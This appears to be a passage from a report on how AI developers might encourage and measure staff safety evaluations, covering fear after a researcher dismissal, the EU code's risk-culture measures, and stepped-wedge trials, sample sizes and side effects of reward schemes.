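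Vroom's formula gives some idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a researcher thinks good work with an outside evaluator has a 50 per cent chance of earning her a promotion, which she values at 5, and a 5 per cent chance of getting her dismissed, which she values at −10. If she also thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of doing the work well, her motivational force is 0.8 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 1.6. If a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate of the risk to 20 per cent, the force falls to 0.4. To restore it to 1.6, the company would have to raise the promotion's value to her from 5 to 8, which would cost much more than convincing her that the risk is small.

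The effect may also be narrower than the three researchers fear. Staff may keep running deception tests inside the company as before, since these involve no contact with outsiders. Some staff may know more about the case than the public does and agree with the decision. Well-known researchers can find another job quickly, so dismissal threatens them less than it does a junior colleague. Work with outside evaluators is most likely to suffer, particularly informal conversations in which someone mentions a worrying result before she is sure of it.

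A company could look for signs of fear in its own records. Frightened staff might ask lawyers to approve routine messages, move discussions from shared channels to private ones, or stop disagreeing with release decisions in meetings. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but a sudden change right after a dismissal would be stronger evidence of fear.

Clear rules are the obvious remedy, and the dismissed researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could list what staff may share with a named evaluator, appoint someone to answer questions within a day, and promise not to punish anyone for following a written answer. In serious cases involving safety staff, a reviewer outside the person's chain of command could check whether the company has punished similar conduct in other teams. The company could then publish an anonymised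 summary of the rule that someone broke, so that other staff know what is not allowed without learning the confidential information.

Rules help only if staff trust them. If staff think their employer invented a reason to remove a critic, they may expect it to use a new policy as a pretext for removing others. A record of people who delayed a release and were later promoted would be more convincing than a policy.

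### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both fear of speaking up and incentives. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers the safety chapter for download and describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

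Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". They also undertake to ensure that the people responsible for managing the most serious risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure then gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture, four of which bear directly on rewards and fear:

- Staff who assess or reduce risks have incentives, and enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
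- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's safety framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The other three are clear messages from leaders, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and yearly reminders of the company's policy on protecting whistleblowers.

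These indicators are examples. A signatory has to promote a healthy risk culture, but the measure doesn't require it to run a survey or pay evaluators in a particular way. Companies can therefore find what works for them, but a company could also do very little and make it sound adequate. That second possibility deserves some attention, since SaferAI gave most developers' published plans low scores on risk culture.

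The example about retaliation covers demotion, poor appraisals and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal, but it concerns information for "competent authorities", meaning public regulators. METR is a private organisation, so the example does not clearly cover conversations with it, and the OpenAI dispute is partly about such conversations. A developer that wants staff to talk frankly to outside evaluators would need to extend the same protection to those conversations itself.

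To protect evaluators' independence, a developer could start by checking who writes their appraisals. If an evaluator is appraised by the manager whose launch she might delay, she has a reason to judge the model leniently. Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests giving responsibility for monitoring risks to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The same executive could have the final say on evaluators' pay and promotion.

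An anonymous survey would be the easiest way to learn whether people are afraid to speak up, especially if the company could compare the results with those from before a controversial dismissal. If managers' bonuses depended on the answers, some managers would let their teams know which answers they wanted, so the company should keep the scores out of managers' pay. An outside organisation should run the survey and report results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

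## Testing whether a reward scheme works

An anonymous survey can show whether staff are afraid to speak up, but not whether a reward led anyone to test models more often or more carefully. To find that out, a developer has to compare what staff did on teams that had the reward with what staff did on similar teams that did not. No AI developer seems to have published such a comparison, so the examples below come from other workplaces, mainly hospitals and an airline.

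### What to measure

| Step | What the developer wants to know | Source that doesn't rely on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Did she finish the course? | The course register |
| Skill | Can she detect deception when asked? | A practical test on a model trained to deceive, marked by someone who doesn't know her team |
| First use | Has she evaluated a real model? | Project records and test logs |
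| Use after six months | Is she still doing it? | The same records at a later release |
| Quality of use | Could a reviewer rely on her evaluation? | Expert review of a random sample, with names, teams and dates removed |

Asking people how much they use their training would bring back same-source bias. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of how much the source matters. It covers 22 randomised trials of safety training, for workers ranging from nurses to miners. The better trials produced 13 estimates of the effect on behaviour, with a median of 1.09 standard deviations, a large effect. The median was 1.35 for the seven estimates based on questionnaires, but only about 0.3 for the six based on observation. Self-report may not explain the whole gap, because the courses also differed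 and most of the estimates in each set came from a single study.

The main measure of quality should be the share of *all* eligible researchers who produced an adequate evaluation. If reviewers compare only completed evaluations, a scheme that attracts beginners could appear to lower quality even though more people are doing good work.

A trial of bonuses for American doctors is a good model for the review. *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care* (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2013) tested paying doctors at veterans' clinics for treating high blood pressure well. Every four months, reviewers who didn't know which doctors could earn bonuses read the records of 40 randomly chosen patients per doctor. Doctors who received individual bonuses improved by about 8 percentage points more than those offered nothing. Bonuses for the whole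 practice made no clear difference.

Blind reviewers who see only the paperwork can mistake better record-keeping for better work. Hysong, SoRelle and colleagues interviewed staff at the same clinics for *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* (2017). One doctor had learned to record work where reviewers would look for it, and said "now I know how to play the game". Rerunning a sample of evaluations would help with this problem too.

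### Better behaviour and fewer accidents

A good evaluation matters only if it helps prevent harm. Robson and colleagues assessed behaviour and health separately, and found strong evidence that training improved behaviour. But its median effect on injuries, illnesses and symptoms was −0.04 standard deviations, or practically nothing. They still recommend training, but warn employers not to expect large health benefits.

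The health result doesn't prove that safer behaviour was useless. Most of the courses were short, and the negative estimates came from two studies in which office workers reported their own aches and pains, which training may have made them notice more. *From Volume to Value*, a 2026 review of payments for preventive healthcare, also found more consistent effects on what clinicians did than on how patients fared.

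An AI developer would have even more trouble measuring accidents. If 2 per cent of releases led to a serious incident, a trial would need about 2,300 releases per group to detect a fall to 1 per cent. The developer can instead count the planted failures that its evaluations catch and the real failures that outside testers find after its own tests missed them. These counts measure safety more directly than the number of evaluations does, but neither shows that the scheme prevented an accident.

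### The effect of being watched

People often change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. In one intensive care unit, cameras showed staff cleaning their hands on about 42 per cent of the occasions when they should have, before and after a period of open observation. While a nurse openly watched, the figure was about 64 per cent, according to *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*.

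Highly paid professionals react too. *A New Approach to an Age-Old Problem* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2016) studied all 335 eligible captains at the airline Virgin Atlantic. Every captain was told that the researchers would track three fuel-saving habits. Some captains received monthly feedback, some also received personal targets, and others could earn donations to charity by meeting their targets.

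Captains in the control group had no targets or donations, but the share of their flights that met the fuel standard between take-off and landing still rose from 31 to 48 per cent. Targets added about 4 points, and donations had no clear further effect. If the study had only compared captains before and after they received targets, the targets would have appeared to produce a gain of about 20 points.

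The airline had no unmonitored captains for comparison, so something other than monitoring may have contributed to the control group's rise. Even so, an AI developer should start collecting records in the same way from every team several months before it offers a reward.

### A staggered rollout

Software companies can run randomised trials on their own staff. Suh (2024), in *Dear Diary*, describes one that tested an AI coding tool in a real workplace, using coding data as well as developers' beliefs. For a reward scheme, the most practical version is probably a staggered rollout, in which every team eventually joins and a random draw decides the order. A developer with 36 teams could do it like this:

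| Teams | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st nine drawn | No reward | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| 2nd nine drawn | No reward | No reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| 3rd nine drawn | No reward | No reward | No reward | Reward | Reward |
| 4th nine drawn | No reward | No reward | No reward | No reward | Reward |

Researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it where an organisation expects a measure to do more good than harm, or can't introduce it everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns that if measurement is the main reason for making some groups wait, there must be real doubt about the benefit. The evidence on rewards is mixed enough to meet that condition.

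The developer should randomise whole teams because colleagues share a manager, a release schedule and often the evaluation itself. If only half of a team could earn a bonus, the other half might help, copy or resent them, any of which would distort the comparison. Petersen and colleagues randomised whole hospitals for a similar reason. Gosnell and colleagues could randomise individual captains because each captain's flights had their own records and the feedback went to captains' homes.

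A staggered rollout also separates the effect of the reward from the effects of changes that reach everyone, such as better AI agents or a rush to match a rival's launch. *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)* (Fuller, Michie and colleagues, 2012) used this design on 60 wards in 16 English and Welsh hospitals. A colleague watched each member of staff for 20 minutes, gave feedback and helped plan improvements. Staff received praise and a certificate to use in their annual appraisal if they had cleaned their hands every time they should have.

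Secret observers who didn't know which wards had started the scheme measured hand-cleaning. In intensive care, the scheme raised it by an estimated 7 to 9 percentage points. Hand-cleaning was getting worse over the three years, and Fuller and colleagues estimate that without the scheme it would have fallen from 63 to 52 per cent in intensive care. With the scheme it ended at 61 per cent, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the benefit.

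Soap purchases in intensive care also rose, by about 31 per cent, which supports the observers' findings. Purchases of alcohol hand-rub, however, did not clearly rise. An AI developer could use the computing time spent on evaluations as a similar second check.

Only 33 of the 60 wards ran the scheme. The gains looked larger in those wards, at 10 to 18 points, but their hand-cleaning had already improved between the draw and the start of the scheme, so they may simply have been better organised. A developer should therefore count every team as part of the scheme from the start date it was assigned in the draw, even if its manager never mentions the reward.

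The design has two drawbacks for testing rewards. Staff who know that a bonus is coming may delay evaluations until they count towards it, so the developer should check whether fewer evaluations are done just before each team joins. The design also suits bonuses and recognition better than promotion criteria, because promotions take years and early teams would get a head start in competing for the same posts.

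### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 30 per cent of researchers now test for deception before a release, and the developer hopes to raise that to 45 per cent. By convention, a trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (its power), and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. In a simple trial with two equal groups, those two choices produce the 7.85 in this formula:

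people per group = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

This assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. People on the same team tend to behave alike, so eight of them provide less information than eight people from different teams. The trial has to be larger by a factor of:

1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation

For teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. Each group then needs about 272 people, or 34 teams. The correlation is a guess until the developer has looked at its own records, and it makes a big difference:

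| Within-team correlation | Multiplier | People per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 160 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 272 | 34 |
| 0.14 | 1.98 | 317 | 40 |
| 0.39 | 3.73 | 597 | 75 |

The two highest correlations are those Petersen and colleagues used to plan their trial, for blood pressure control and prescribing. Both describe doctors within a hospital, so they may not apply to research teams.

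A developer with 288 researchers in 36 teams is too small for the simple trial. With a correlation of 0.1, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent. It could reliably detect only a rise to about 51 per cent or more.

The staggered rollout does better because it measures each team five times and compares the team with itself. A standard calculation suggests that 22 teams would be enough if differences between teams stayed constant and the reward worked at once. If half of those differences changed every quarter, the rollout would need about 28. The developer's 36 teams should therefore be enough, provided most managers run the scheme.

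But 45 per cent is an optimistic target, well above the earlier forecast of 34 per cent for a substantial rise in motivation. Detecting a rise to 34 per cent in a simple trial would take about 3,600 people in each of two groups, or 7,200 in total, which is more than Anthropic's entire staff. If a developer of this size finds no clear effect, it can rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

If two developers of this size pooled their data, they would have 72 teams, enough for the simple trial, which needs 68. They would also learn whether the reward works in more than one company. Each should draw lots among its own teams, so that differences between the companies don't distort the result. They would have to agree on what counts as an evaluation, let an independent group hold the data, and get legal advice, since competition law limits how far employers can coordinate pay.

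### Side effects to track

A reward can improve the behaviour it targets and still make the company less safe. Petersen and colleagues checked whether bonuses had led doctors to lower patients' blood pressure too far, and found no sign of it. An AI developer should check its own scheme for at least four kinds of harm.

Safety work that earns no reward may get worse. Reviewers can check for this by including some of it, such as advice to other teams or attempts to find new kinds of deception, in their blind sample. The decline may be slow, as it was among British family doctors. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, put the typical shortfall in the doctors' unrewarded care at 1.9 percentage points after three years.

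The developer should check any fall in reported incidents against an independent search of the logs, in case staff are concealing more.

A trial of this size will rarely show clearly whether the scheme affects departures. If 20 people leave teams in the scheme and 14 leave an equal-sized group of teams still waiting to join, chance could easily explain the difference. Exit interviews, particularly with experienced safety specialists, may reveal a problem sooner than departure counts.

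The developer can measure trust by running the same anonymous survey before and during the rollout, and interviews would help explain any change. Hysong and colleagues also spoke to staff who had not enrolled in the trial. A developer should do the same, since people who can't earn a reward may be the first to call it unfair. A good scheme may improve morale. Captains who could earn donations for charity reported somewhat higher job satisfaction than the control group, although chance could explain the difference.

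### When to end the scheme

The developer should decide before the trial what result would end the scheme, because managers who have announced a reward will be reluctant to admit that it failed. It should suspend the reward immediately, without waiting for statistical proof, if staff are hiding failures or choosing weak tests to earn it, or if unrewarded safety work clearly deteriorates.

If neither happens, the decision depends on the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. Suppose the company sets this threshold at a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of researchers who produce an adequate evaluation. If the estimated gain is 1 point, with a plausible range from −7 to 9, the company should end the scheme. If the estimated gain is 6 points, with a range from −2 to 14, the result is inconclusive, and the company could extend the trial or pool its data with another developer's.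 The company would also have reason to stop if the number of evaluations rose but the number of adequate ones did not, because the scheme would only be rewarding extra paperwork.

The scheme should not be made permanent just because it succeeds in its first year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the British doctors' typical gain in the care being rewarded was 6.1 percentage points after one year, but only 0.7 after three.

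Ending a scheme also has risks. A year after payments stopped, recorded quality was typically 10.7 points below the level that earlier trends predicted. Petersen and colleagues also found that the doctors' gains shrank after the bonuses ended. An AI developer should therefore make any essential evaluation a condition of release before it withdraws a reward, and keep measuring afterwards.

### What outsiders could ask for

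Investors, regulators and job applicants can't run these trials, but they can ask for the results. Completion rates like Microsoft's are not enough. An outsider could ask a developer to publish:

- the behaviour it rewards in each type of job, and the approximate size of the reward
- the trial plan, dated before the rollout, with the main measure and the result that would end the scheme
- the number of teams that the draw assigned to each start date, and how many actually started
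- results for every step from completion to quality, including disappointing ones
- changes in unrewarded safety work, reported incidents, departures and staff trust.

*Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) describes a reporting guideline for staggered trials. A developer could follow it without revealing how a test works or what any individual did. At Virgin Atlantic, the researchers promised captains that flight managers would not see individual results. An AI developer could make the same promise if it gave the raw data to outside researchers.

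If a company will publish only one measure, the most useful would be the share of releases with a deception evaluation that passed blind review, reported separately for teams in the scheme and teams still waiting to join it. Outsiders would also need to know who reviewed the evaluations, because a company can make almost any scheme look successful by choosing lenient reviewers.
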